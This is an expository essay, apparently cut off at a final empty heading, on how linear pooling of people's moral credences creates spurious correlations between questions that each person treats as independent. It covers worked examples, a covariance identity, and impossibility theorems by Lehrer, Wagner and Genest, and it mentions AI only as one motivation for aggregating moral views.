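# Spurious correlations between moral questions created by linear pooling

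## Moral credences, pooling and independence

Linear pooling combines several people's opinions by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they assign. Two propositions can be correlated in this average even when every member of the group regards them as unrelated, an effect statisticians have known in some form for more than a century. If the propositions are moral ones, a claim about the ethics of eating meat may count as evidence about the ethics of capital punishment in the pooled view, although nobody in the group thinks one bears on the other.

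### Credences in moral claims

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is in a proposition. Credences obey the rules of probability, so someone whose credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7 has credence 0.3 that it won't. People are also unsure about moral matters. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, what a conscientious person should eat may depend on how she deals with her uncertainty about the moral status of animals. She could know all the facts about farms and slaughterhouses and still be undecided, because she is unsure about the moral claim itself.

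Two such claims are A, "raising animals for food is wrong", and B, "the death penalty is always wrong". A person who leans strongly towards A without being certain might have credence 0.8 in it.

Not everyone accepts such numbers. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts intermediate probabilities for moral propositions among the most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt, because a basic moral truth may hold necessarily and it seems odd to call a necessary truth 80% likely. The usual reply is that the 80% measures the person's confidence, as it would for a mathematician's hunch about an unproved conjecture. Non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments are closer to desires than to beliefs, need a substitute for credence, and *Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes the degree to which a person holds conflicting attitudes towards the same thing.

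### Why people pool, and how

In their book *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew list several reasons for combining many opinions into one. A policymaker may want a summary of what the experts think. A board or committee may need a single set of credences so that it can act as a body. Both reasons also apply to moral questions, for instance when an ethics committee has to advise a government and its members disagree.

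Designers of AI systems have a further reason to pool moral views. A system that makes or recommends decisions for many people will sometimes have to take a stance on contested moral questions, and if the stance comes from one person or company, that party dictates to everyone else. An average over many people seems fairer. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a three-step procedure of this sort. Researchers collect people's choices in simulated dilemmas, infer from them a reward function for each person (a numerical scoring of actions or outcomes that would explain their choices), and combine these functions into one for the machine. In the approach to the last step that the paper examines, the machine's credence in an ethical theory represents the proportion of people who endorse the theory. If half of a population prefers deontology, which judges acts by duties and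 prohibitions, and half prefers consequentialism, which judges them by their results, the machine gets credence 0.5 in each.

That proportion is already a linear pool. It is the special case in which every person has credence 0 or 1 and all of them count equally. In general, linear pooling gives each person a weight, which cannot be negative, with all the weights adding up to 1, and sets the group's credence in any proposition X to

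pool(X) = w₁p₁(X) + w₂p₂(X) + … + wₙpₙ(X),

where p₁(X) is the first person's credence in X, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the formula with three epidemiologists whose credences that polio will be eradicated by 2030 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights the pool is 0.5. If the last of them works on something other than polio and so gets a weight of 1/5, with 2/5 for each of her colleagues, the pool drops to 0.46. The pooled numbers always obey the rules of probability if the individual ones do, and this needs no further adjustment. It is easy to see why the method is popular.

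Weights are harder to justify in ethics, where there is no agreed track record for ranking people, and equal weights are the natural default. But the spurious correlation arises with any weights that give at least two disagreeing people some influence.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people decide who should receive a kidney, notes that aggregation is attractive for policy because it allows everyone to apply the same rule. It also says that aggregated preferences should represent those of the individuals behind them. A pool in which A and B are correlated, though no individual connects them, seems, at least on its face, not to meet that requirement.

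### Two questions, four states

Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers. Each complete combination is a state: both claims true, only A true, only B true, neither true. Suppose that Ruth has credence 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, and that she spreads her confidence over the four states like this:

| Ruth | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
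| A false | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The top left cell holds Ruth's joint credence in A and B, that is, her credence that both are true. Her credences in the single claims are the totals at the edges, and they do not determine the cells inside the table. With totals of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, the joint credence could be anything from 0.40 to 0.60. It cannot exceed her credence in B, and if it were below 0.40, the four cells could add up to 1 only if one of them were negative. So asking Ruth about A and then about B does not reveal how she thinks the two are related.

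Her answer, in this table, is that they are unrelated. Two propositions are independent for a person if the joint credence equals the product of the single credences, and 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.48. The same fact has a more intuitive form in terms of conditional credence, which is the credence a person has in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. One obtains it by dividing the joint credence by the credence in the proposition supposed:

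p(A given B) = p(A and B) / p(B) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

Ruth's credence in A is 0.80 whether or not she supposes B. If an argument convinced her that the death penalty is always wrong, and she learned nothing else from it, her view of farming would not change. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), Yule thought this second way of stating independence made its meaning clearer, and he used smallpox as an example. Vaccination and smallpox attack are independent if the percentage of vaccinated people is the same among those attacked as in the population at large. He also pointed out that with two attributes one needs to check only a single cell of the table, because if one cell equals the product of its row and column totals, the other three must as well.

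Many people would fill in the table differently. Someone who objects to all deliberate killing, whether of animals or murderers, has the same reason for accepting both claims, so coming to accept B would make her more confident of A. With the same marginal credences of 0.8 and 0.6, her joint credence might be 0.55. Ruth, however, thinks A depends on what animals are owed and B on what a state may do to the guilty, and she sees no connection between the two.

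### What averaging does to Ruth and Owen

Now add Owen, who doubts both claims. His credence is 0.2 in each, and he too considers them independent, so his joint credence is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Pool the two of them with equal weights:

| | Credence in A | Credence in B | Joint credence | Product of the single credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Owen | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
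| Pool | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The pooled joint credence in A and B is 0.26, but independence would require 0.20. The pooled conditional credence in A given B is 0.26 / 0.40, or 0.65. A decision-maker who adopted the pooled credences and then became convinced of B would have to raise her credence in A from 0.50 to 0.65. If she instead became convinced that B is false, she would have to lower it to 0.40. Neither Ruth nor Owen would change their credence in A in either case.

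The correlation arises because Ruth is more confident than Owen in both claims. Supposing that B is true gives Ruth's credences more weight in the pool, because she thought B likely and Owen did not. Since she also thinks A likely, the pooled credence in A rises. If they had disagreed about B but agreed about A, the change in weight would not have affected the pooled credence in A, and the claims would have remained independent.

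### Three things called independence

In the literature on pooling, "independence" refers to at least three different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

So far, "independence" has meant independence of propositions, which is a relation between two claims within a single set of credences. A and B are independent in Ruth's credences and in Owen's, but dependent in the pool.

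Whether people formed their opinions independently of one another is a separate matter. Ruth and Owen may never have met, or they may have taken the same ethics course, and this can make a large difference to how much weight agreement deserves. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same one. On the view they report, the doctor should become more confident, and they find that kind of verdict still more compelling when people hold different private information. But this kind of independence makes no difference to the arithmetic above, since credences of 0.48 and 0.04 average to 0.26 however Ruth and Owen formed them.

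Eventwise independence, as Elkin and Pettigrew call it, requires a pooling rule to make the group's credence in a proposition depend only on the members' credences in that proposition. In their example, the group's credence that a coin will land heads should not vary with what its members think about global temperatures. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, call almost the same condition "Irrelevance of Alternatives". Linear pooling satisfies eventwise independence, which helps explain how spurious correlations arise. The pooled credence in "A and B" depends only on the members' credences in that conjunction, 0.48 and 0.04, so it need not equal the product of the pooled credences in A and in B. A rule can therefore satisfy eventwise independence and still fail independence preservation, which requires that whatever every individual treats as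 independent stays independent in the pool.

### Yule, Lehrer and Laddaga

Yule met the problem in records of heredity, in a section on the fallacies that come from mixing distinct records. He imagined an attribute that no one inherits, found in half of all fathers and sons but only 10% of mothers and daughters. Both parent and child would have it in 25% of father–son pairs and 1% of mother–daughter pairs. If the two records were mixed in equal parts, both would have it in 13% of pairs. Since 30% of parents and 30% of children in the mixed record have the attribute, chance alone would give 9%. About 43% of the children whose parents have the attribute also have it, compared with 30% of all children. Anyone who saw only the mixed record would conclude that the attribute runs in families.

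The calculation is the same if Ruth's credences replace the male record and Owen's replace the female one. Yule also saw that the false association can be negative. If father–daughter pairs were mixed with mother–son pairs, parents with the attribute would seem to have fewer children with it than other parents do. He credited the statistician Karl Pearson with the corresponding result for continuous quantities, and used the phrase "spurious correlation" when discussing that result.

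Pooled credences differ from Yule's mixed record in one way. The record accurately describes the mixed population, in which 43% of those children do have the attribute. Yule called the inheritance illusory because the obvious physical reading of the figures was wrong. It is less clear what pooled credences describe, and so less clear what would make them wrong.

The problem entered the philosophy of group opinion in the 1970s through Keith Lehrer's account of what it would be for a group of disagreeing people to reach a rational consensus. In his and Wagner's later summary, the members assess one another's expertise over repeated rounds until they all share the same weights, and the consensus is the average of their probabilities with those weights. Robert Laddaga replied in the journal *Synthese* in 1977. He objected mainly to the averaging itself, because the averaged probabilities may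 make two propositions dependent even when every member treats them as independent. He thought this a serious defect because, in words that Lehrer and Wagner quote, "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent". On his view, people who call two things independent are reporting a belief about how the world works, and a method that claims to express their consensus ought to preserve it. Lehrer and Wagner answered six years later that losing the independence was no cause for concern.

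Ruth seems to fit Laddaga's description rather well. She judges A and B to be unrelated because of her view of what each claim depends on, and Owen also judges them to be unrelated. This may be the only thing about farming and executions on which they agree, and averaging their credences does not preserve it.

Whether that should worry anyone who pools moral credences depends first on the size of the correlation, since one too small to notice would hardly justify changing methods. It also depends on whether any reasonable pooling rule avoids the effect and, given that linear pooling does not, on how to tell a pooled correlation that is a mistake from one that carries real information about the people in the pool. It makes sense to compare the drawbacks of other rules only after that is settled. The remaining questions are empirical: how strongly moral views correlate across a population and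 why, whether the resulting correlation would change what an AI system decides, and how to find out whether a language model has learned it.

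## How to calculate the correlation that averaging creates

When everyone in a group treats A and B as independent, the correlation in their pool depends on how credences in A and B vary together from one person to the next. If the people who are confident of A also tend to be confident of B, the pooled credence in both A and B will exceed the product of the pooled credences in each, by an amount that can be calculated exactly. The derivation needs only the definitions of linear pooling and independence. The derivation and the examples below are original calculations, except where an author is named.

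### The covariance identity

Let aᵢ be person i's credence in A, bᵢ the same person's credence in B, and wᵢ that person's weight. Because person i treats the claims as independent, his or her joint credence is aᵢbᵢ. Linear pooling averages joint credences like any others, so

pool(A and B) = w₁a₁b₁ + w₂a₂b₂ + … + wₙaₙbₙ.

Now write ā for the pooled credence in A and b̄ for the pooled credence in B. Independence in the pool would require the joint credence to equal āb̄. But an average of products is usually different from the product of the averages, and here the difference is

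pool(A and B) − āb̄ = w₁(a₁ − ā)(b₁ − b̄) + … + wₙ(aₙ − ā)(bₙ − b̄).

We can check this by multiplying out the brackets on the right, which gives four terms for each person: wᵢaᵢbᵢ, −wᵢaᵢb̄, −wᵢābᵢ and wᵢāb̄. Summed over everyone, the first terms give the pooled joint credence, the second and third each give −āb̄, and the last give āb̄ because the weights sum to 1. The total is the pooled joint credence minus āb̄.

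The right-hand side is the between-person covariance, which is the weighted covariance across people of their credences on the two questions. A person adds a positive amount to it if their credences are both above average or both below average, and a negative amount if one is above and the other below.

The covariance also determines the spillover, which is how much settling one question changes the pooled credence on another that every individual treats as unrelated. Dividing the pooled joint credence by ā gives the pooled credence in B given A, so becoming certain of A raises the pooled credence in B by the covariance divided by ā. Becoming certain that A is false lowers it by the covariance divided by 1 − ā, so the less expected answer has the larger effect.

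### Two camps

Suppose a population consists of two equally weighted camps. Members of camp 1 have credence 0.8 in A (raising animals for food is wrong) and 0.7 in B (the death penalty is always wrong). Members of camp 2 have credences of 0.3 and 0.2. Nobody in either camp sees a connection between the claims, so each camp's credence in a combination of answers is the product of its credences in the individual answers.

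| State | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Pool | Required for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.2475 |
| Only A true | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.3025 |
| Only B true | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.2025 |
| Neither true | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.2475 |

The pooled credences are 0.55 in A and 0.45 in B. Their product is 0.2475, but the pooled joint credence is 0.31, which is 0.0625 higher. The identity gives the same figure, because each camp's credences differ from the pooled credences by 0.25 in the same direction on both questions, and 0.25 × 0.25 is 0.0625.

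The pooled credence in B is 0.31 / 0.55, or about 0.56, if A is true, and 0.14 / 0.45, or about 0.31, if A is false. So a decision-maker who used the pooled credences would lean slightly against B at first, at 0.45, but would lean towards it after a conclusive argument about farm animals established A. The same argument would leave members of camp 1 at 0.7 and members of camp 2 at 0.2. I think most people would notice an effect this large if they knew where to look.

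### Two people, or two opinions

With only two people the identity has a simpler form. If the first has weight w and the second 1 − w, then

pool(A and B) − āb̄ = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

For Ruth and Owen this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, the difference between their pooled joint credence of 0.26 and the 0.20 that independence would require. The formula also covers larger groups if every member holds one of the same two pairs of credences. In that case w is the combined weight of everyone who holds the first pair.

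Elkin and Pettigrew prove a theorem about the two-person case, which they see as underlying Laddaga's exchange with Lehrer and Wagner. If two people both treat the propositions as independent, the propositions are independent in the pool only when the product on the right is zero, which happens only if one person has all the weight or the two people agree on the probability of at least one proposition. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that linear pooling extremely rarely preserves independence.

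That is correct for exact independence, but the product can be very small without being zero. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example in which one agent has credence 0.5 in each of two events and the other has 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the pooled joint credence is 0.365, and the product of the pooled single credences, 0.65 and 0.55, is 0.3575. The difference is only 0.0075, because the agents nearly agree about the second event. Learning that the first event has occurred would raise the pooled credence in the second from 0.55 to about 0.56. (Anyone checking the example should know that the printed pool contains a slip: the credence that only the first event occurs should be 0.285 instead of 0.41.)

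Even this small difference matters to Pennock and Wellman because they want to represent a group's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow wherever one event depends directly on another. The pool's network needs an arrow between the two events, although neither agent's network has one. A change of one percentage point is unlikely to matter to someone who only wants a reasonable credence in the second event.

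Unequal weights also shrink the covariance. If camp 1 had 90% of the weight, w(1 − w) would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, and the covariance from 0.0625 to 0.0225. But a small minority can still have a large effect on the conditional credences. If 10% of the weight belongs to people who are certain of both claims, and everyone else is certain that both are false, the covariance is only 0.09, but learning A would raise the pooled credence in B from 0.1 to 1.

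The covariance is negative if the person who is more confident of A is less confident of B. Lehrer and Wagner use a case of this kind in a proof about pooling rules in general. One person has credence 1/3 in one proposition and 2/3 in another, and everyone else has 2/3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. They all treat the propositions as independent, so each has joint credence 2/9. If the one person has half the weight, the pooled joint credence is still 2/9, but both pooled single credences are 1/2, so the propositions are no longer independent, which would require a joint credence of 1/4.

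### Three or more people

For larger groups one can add up the two-person effects. Every pair of people i and j contributes

wᵢwⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ),

and the sum over all pairs is the between-person covariance. Some pairs may contribute positive amounts and others negative ones, so the total can be zero even if everyone disagrees with everyone else on both questions. Here is an example with equal weights:

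| | Credence in A | Credence in B | Joint credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Second person | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Third person | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The pooled joint credence is exactly 0.5 × 0.5. The first and second people disagree in opposite directions on the two questions, which creates a negative covariance, but the other two pairs cancel it. The conditions in the two-person theorem are therefore not necessary in a larger group. A change in the weights can easily upset this cancellation. If the first person's weight rises to 1/2 and the others have 1/4 each, the covariance is about −0.003.

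Approximate cancellation may be quite common in a large population. Suppose that people's credences in A are unrelated to their credences in B, and that the standard deviation on each question is 0.3, which is a wide spread. A random group of 100 people would then typically have a covariance of about 0.009, positive or negative, and a group of 10,000 would have about 0.0009. For averaging to create a large correlation in a large pool, people must disagree on both questions, and their positions on one must also be related to their positions on the other.

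### When people see a connection themselves

So far nobody has thought that A bears on B. In a real population some people will, like the opponent of all deliberate killing. Let cᵢ be the difference between person i's joint credence and aᵢbᵢ. It is zero for someone who treats the claims as independent and positive for someone who takes each to support the other. The joint credence is then aᵢbᵢ + cᵢ, and averaging gives the general form of the identity:

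pool(A and B) − āb̄ = (weighted average of the cᵢ) + (between-person covariance).

The law of total covariance splits the pooled covariance into two parts. The first is the average within-person covariance, which reflects connections people draw between the questions. The second comes from disagreement between people and would exist even if no one connected the questions.

Suppose the opponent of all killing replaces Ruth. She has Ruth's credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in the single claims, but her joint credence is 0.55 instead of 0.48, so her covariance is 0.07. Owen's is still zero, so their average is 0.035. Adding the between-person covariance, which is still 0.06, gives a total of 0.095. A little over a third of the pooled covariance now comes from a connection that one of the two people believes in.

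An ordinary survey of yes-or-no questions can't separate the two parts on its own, because it only shows how many people gave each combination of answers. Suppose 31% say yes to both questions, 24% only to A, 14% only to B and 31% to neither. The two camps above could produce these figures if each person said yes with a probability equal to his or her credence, but so could a population in which everyone has credence 0.55 in A, 0.45 in B and 0.31 in both. All of the covariance in the first population is between people, who see no connection between A and B, while everyone in the second agrees and sees the connection.

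It may be more realistic to assume that people say yes whenever their credence is above 0.5. Everyone in camp 1 would then say yes to both questions, and everyone in camp 2 would say no to both. The answers would be perfectly correlated, even though the correlation in the pooled credences is only about 0.25.

Asking for credences in A and B instead of yes or no answers gives the between-person covariance exactly, but it doesn't determine the cᵢ. Ruth's joint credence could still be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, and Owen's anywhere from 0 to 0.20, so the covariance in their pool could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. At the bottom of that range, the connections they draw between the claims would be negative and would exactly cancel the effect of their disagreement. To find the actual covariance, one has to ask each of them a third question, about how the claims are related.

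### Alignment and polarisation

A covariance of 0.0625 is hard to judge as large or small because the largest possible value depends on the pooled credences. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is easier to interpret. For two yes-or-no propositions, it is the covariance divided by √(ā(1 − ā)) × √(b̄(1 − b̄)). For the two camps, that gives 0.0625 / 0.2475, or about 0.25.

If everyone treats the claims as independent, one can split this number into parts. The between-person covariance equals r × √Var(a) × √Var(b), where r is the correlation across people between their credences in A and their credences in B, and Var is the weighted variance across people. Hence

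pooled correlation = r × √(Var(a) / (ā(1 − ā))) × √(Var(b) / (b̄(1 − b̄))).

The first factor, r, measures alignment, or how reliably a person's position on one question goes with their position on the other. The other two measure polarisation, or how spread out people's credences on a question are relative to the widest spread possible with the same average. Credences lie between 0 and 1, so squaring one never makes it larger. Var(a), which is the average of a² minus ā², is therefore at most ā − ā² = ā(1 − ā), and equals this only if everyone's credence in A is 0 or 1. The polarisation factors therefore lie between 0 and 1, and the pooled correlation can't be stronger than the alignment.

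In the two-camp example, alignment is perfect, as it always is when there are only two opinions and they differ on both questions. Each polarisation factor is √(0.0625 / 0.2475), or about 0.5, and their product is the 0.25 above.

The next table shows how much polarisation affects the correlation. In each row, the population is split evenly on each question, and 75% of people are on the same side of both, which makes the alignment 0.5. The rows differ only in how confident people are.

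| Credences on the two sides | Polarisation factor | Pooled correlation | Pooled credence in B, given A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If people say yes when their credence is above 0.5, all four populations would give identical answers to a yes-or-no survey. But learning that A is true changes the pooled credence in B by one percentage point in the first population and by 25 in the last. The correlation is proportional to the polarisation on each question, so doubling the polarisation on both makes the correlation four times as strong.

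People who are certain produce the largest effect. If someone has credence 1 in A, her joint credence in A and B must equal her credence in B, so the two claims are independent under her credences. She may believe that A and B must be either both true or both false, but her credences can't express this connection. In a population of such people, all of the covariance comes from differences between people, even if each of them would argue that the claims are connected.

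This matters for the approach that Szabo and Modgil examine, which uses the proportion of people who endorse a view as the machine's credence in it. Counting every endorsement as certainty sets both polarisation factors to 1. If most of the people counted were hesitant, this will greatly overstate the correlation that their real credences would produce.

### Finding the effect in a set of credences

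If the credences a person gives for the four states don't add up to 1, they need fixing before anyone can test them for independence. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares two ways to do this. One adds the same amount to every credence, or subtracts it, and the other multiplies every credence by the same factor. In his example, Amira has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. Adding 0.2 to each gives 0.7 and 0.3, while multiplying each by 5/3 gives about 0.83 and 0.17.

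Pettigrew proves that the equal shift gives the same result whether one repairs people's credences before or after linear pooling, whereas with rescaling the order can matter. That is a reason to prefer the shift, but the shift can also create a slight dependence that a person never expressed. Suppose Ruth overstates all her credences by a tenth, so that they add up to 1.10. Rescaling restores her original table. Subtracting 0.025 from each state leaves her with a joint credence of 0.503, where independence would require about 0.506. Independence depends only on the ratios between her credences in the four states, which rescaling preserves. It therefore seems safer to rescale each person's credences first and then pool them.

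With that done, the test takes a few steps:

1. Obtain three numbers from each person: the credence in A, the credence in B, and the credence in B on the supposition that A is true. If the last two are equal, the person treats the claims as independent.
2. For each person, subtract the second number from the third and multiply the result by the first. This gives cᵢ. Average it over everyone, using the same weights as the pool.
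3. Calculate the between-person covariance from the credences in A and B. Together with the average from step 2, it should equal the pooled joint credence minus the product of the pooled single credences.
4. Divide the between-person covariance by ā, and then by 1 − ā, to see how far settling A either way would move the pooled credence in B through disagreement alone. Compare this with the change that would alter a decision.
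5. Reverse the wording of some questions. Replacing B with its negation should change the sign of the covariance and leave its size alone. If the sign stays the same, some respondents may simply be giving high numbers to everything.
6. Repeat this for every pair of questions. Twenty questions make 190 pairs, and if the respondents are a sample from a larger population, some pairs will look correlated by chance.

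## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems limit how far a different pooling rule can avoid the correlations that averaging creates. According to these theorems, only a dictatorial rule can preserve independence and also meet certain other requirements that look reasonable. For someone who pools moral credences, the practical questions are which of the other requirements she could give up and how many states she has to distinguish.

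### Pooling each proposition by itself

The first theorem is about linear pooling and doesn't mention independent propositions at all. János Aczél and Carl Wagner published it in 1980, and Kevin McConway reached much the same result in 1981. For a state s, let p₁(s), …, pₙ(s) be the members' credences in it and p(s) the pooled credence. The theorem has two conditions:

- State-wise pooling: p(s) = fₛ(p₁(s), …, pₙ(s)). The pooled credence in a state depends only on the members' credences in that state, although the function fₛ may differ from one state to another.
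- Zero preservation: if p₁(s) = … = pₙ(s) = 0, then p(s) = 0. If everyone rules a state out, so does the pool.

If there are at least three states, the only rules that meet both conditions are linear pools, with the same weights for every state.

Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a proof whose main step is short. Suppose the members' credences in the first state form a list x, their credences in the second form a list y, and the third state gets whatever each person has left. The pooled credences must add up to 1, so

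f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Now let everyone move all their credence in the first state to the second. By zero preservation the first state contributes nothing to the pool, and therefore

f₂(x + y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves f₂(x + y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y). Setting y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function, and the same argument works for any other pair of states. This function f satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and because credences are never negative, f must be a weighted sum. The weights must add up to 1 because the pooled credences do.

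The argument needs a third state to hold fixed while credence moves between the other two. With a single yes-or-no question there isn't one, and other rules are possible. Three people could take the median of their credences in A, for instance. The median credence in A and the median credence in not-A always add up to 1. But suppose the three disagree about whether punishment should aim at retribution, deterrence or rehabilitation, and each gives 0.6 to a different aim and 0.2 to the other two. All three medians are then 0.2, and they add up to only 0.6. (For this reason the theorem needs the three-state condition, which Elkin and Pettigrew leave out when they state it.)

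So the theorem applies to a committee that pools credences in three possible answers to one question, or that separately pools credences in each combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions. It doesn't apply if the committee pools only credences in A.

Dropping zero preservation gains very little. Wagner reports that the remaining state-wise rules mix the members' credences with a fixed set of credences that no member has to hold. Some of these rules use negative weights, so the pooled credence in a state falls as a member's credence in it rises.

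Another of his results concerns credences collected on a scale. If people may answer only in multiples of 10%, and the pooled credences must also be multiples of 10%, then with three or more states every state-wise rule either copies one person or ignores everybody. So it is better to let the pool take values between those the respondents could choose.

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) give three reasons for pooling each proposition by itself. The first is democratic, that the group's view on an issue should depend on its members' views on that issue. The other two are practical. The method needs less information than a rule that uses all the propositions together, and it prevents some kinds of manipulation. Otherwise, whoever writes the questionnaire might be able to change the pooled credence in A by adding or removing B.

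A committee can't avoid the theorem by asking only about three separate claims, and never about their combinations, if it accepts a stronger form of respect for agreement. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a result of Dietrich and List in which the pooled credences must be compatible with any certainty that all the members might privately share. Suppose that everyone's credences in three claims add up to 1. Each person could then be certain that exactly one of the claims is true, so the pooled credences must also add up to 1. The three claims then behave like three states, and Wagner's argument applies to them. With only two claims, the median still meets the requirement.

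This version forces the committee to average its credences in each claim, but doesn't constrain the joint credences, since the committee hasn't asked for any. A spurious correlation appears only when the committee also averages the credences in "A and B".

### Adding independence preservation

Lehrer and Wagner used the first theorem to answer Laddaga. They added his requirement to the two conditions above. In symbols, for any propositions u and t,

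if pᵢ(u and t) = pᵢ(u) × pᵢ(t) for every person i, then p(u and t) = p(u) × p(t).

With three or more states, only dictatorial rules meet all three conditions. Laddaga could not easily reject zero preservation because, as Lehrer and Wagner point out, it is equivalent to a condition he had endorsed. Under that condition, if everyone is certain that two propositions are not both true, the pooled probability that both are true should be zero.

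The proof uses the first theorem, which implies that the rule is a linear pool. At least one person, d, has a positive weight w. Let d have credences of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 in the first three states, and let everyone else have 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Everyone assigns zero to any further states. Let u be "the first or the second state obtains" and t be "the second or the third state obtains". Both are true only in the second state.

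| | Credence in u | Credence in t | Credence in u and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person d | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pool | 1 − w/2 | 1/2 + w/2 | 1/2 |

In each person's row the joint credence equals the product of the other two. For the pool to preserve this independence,

(1 − w/2)(1/2 + w/2) = 1/2,

which simplifies to w(1 − w) = 0. Since w is not 0, it must be 1, and d has all the weight.

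Each person in this example is certain of one of the two propositions, which might seem an odd kind of independence, but three states allow no other kind. Someone who is unsure about two propositions and treats them as independent must give some credence to all four combinations of answers, and that takes four states. Lehrer and Wagner therefore give a second version, in which d has credences of 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9 and everyone else has 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. These are the people from the earlier example, who hold credences of 1/3 and 2/3 in two propositions, in opposite orders. The same steps lead again to w(1 − w) = 0, although no one is certain of either proposition.

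The four-state version applies directly to A and B. Suppose an ethics committee pools its members' credences in "A and B", "only A", "only B" and "neither" one at a time, and gives no credence to any combination that all its members rule out. Unless the committee always adopts the same member's credences, its members could each treat A and B as independent while the committee's pooled credences do not.

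### Rules that rescale

This result doesn't apply to geometric pooling, which multiplies the credences in each state and then rescales the products to add up to 1. The rescaling makes the pooled credence in one state depend on the credences in all the others. Lehrer and Wagner thought it would be very difficult to describe every rule that respects independence and exclusivity if pooling doesn't have to be state-wise.

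Christian Genest and Carl Wagner settled a large part of the question in 1987. As Pennock and Wellman report, their theorem covers every rule of the form

p(s) = g(p₁(s), …, pₙ(s)) / (the sum of the same expression over all states).

The function g scores each state using only the members' credences in that state, and the division rescales the scores. Linear and geometric pooling both have this form, as do rescaled medians and most of the other rules in the literature. With five or more states, only dictatorial rules of this form preserve every independence the members share. This result does not require the pool to respect unanimous agreement. A 1984 article by Wagner contains one of the earlier proofs that linear pooling fails to preserve shared independence.

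To see why a fifth state matters, add a third claim, C: "the law should forbid both practices because both are wrong". C can be true only if A and B are both true, so it splits the state in which both are true in two and makes five states in all. A and B are independent in the pool if

score(both) × score(neither) = score(only A) × score(only B),

where score(both) is now the sum of two scores, one with C true and one with C false. Suppose people change their minds about C but keep the same total credence in "both". Their views of A and B haven't changed, and they still treat the claims as independent. The scores of the other three states haven't changed either. For the equation to hold before and after, the two parts of "both" must have the same total score however people divide their credence between them. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, behaves like this. Pennock and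 Wellman sketch the original argument with a third question that divides the state in which neither claim is true.

Geometric pooling fails the test, as the next table shows. Two people each have credence 0.5 in A and in B, and treat A and B as independent. Given that both practices are wrong, the first person is 90% confident that the law should forbid them, and the second is only 10% confident.

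| State | First person | Second person | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true, C true | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Both true, C false | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| Only A true | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| Only B true | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| Neither true | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.278 |

The pooled credence in A is about 0.44, but it is only 0.375 conditional on B. The two people agree about everything that concerns A and B, but their disagreement about the law still makes the claims dependent. Linear pooling would not have created this dependence, because people who agree on both questions have no between-person covariance.

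If the same two people say nothing about C, there are four states with 0.25 in each, and the geometric pool is also 0.25 in each. Geometric pooling preserves independence for other credences over four states too. "Both", "only A", "only B" and "neither" are then single states, and independence means that the credence in "both" times the credence in "neither" equals the credence in "only A" times the credence in "only B". A geometric mean carries any such equation over from the individuals to the pool, and the rescaling cancels because it affects both sides equally. The same holds for compounds of A and B, because any two independent propositions about which people are unsure divide the four states into four single ones. With a fifth state, one side of the equation contains a sum, and the geometric mean of a sum usually differs from the sum of the geometric means.

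This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Elkin and Pettigrew write that no non-dictatorial multiplicative rule, a class that includes geometric pooling, preserves independence. Pennock and Wellman write that geometric pooling always preserves independence between two events when they are the only events. The first claim holds for five or more states and the second for four. Three logically unrelated yes-or-no questions make eight states, so the first claim applies to anyone who pools three such moral questions together.

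### Protecting only the questions people asked

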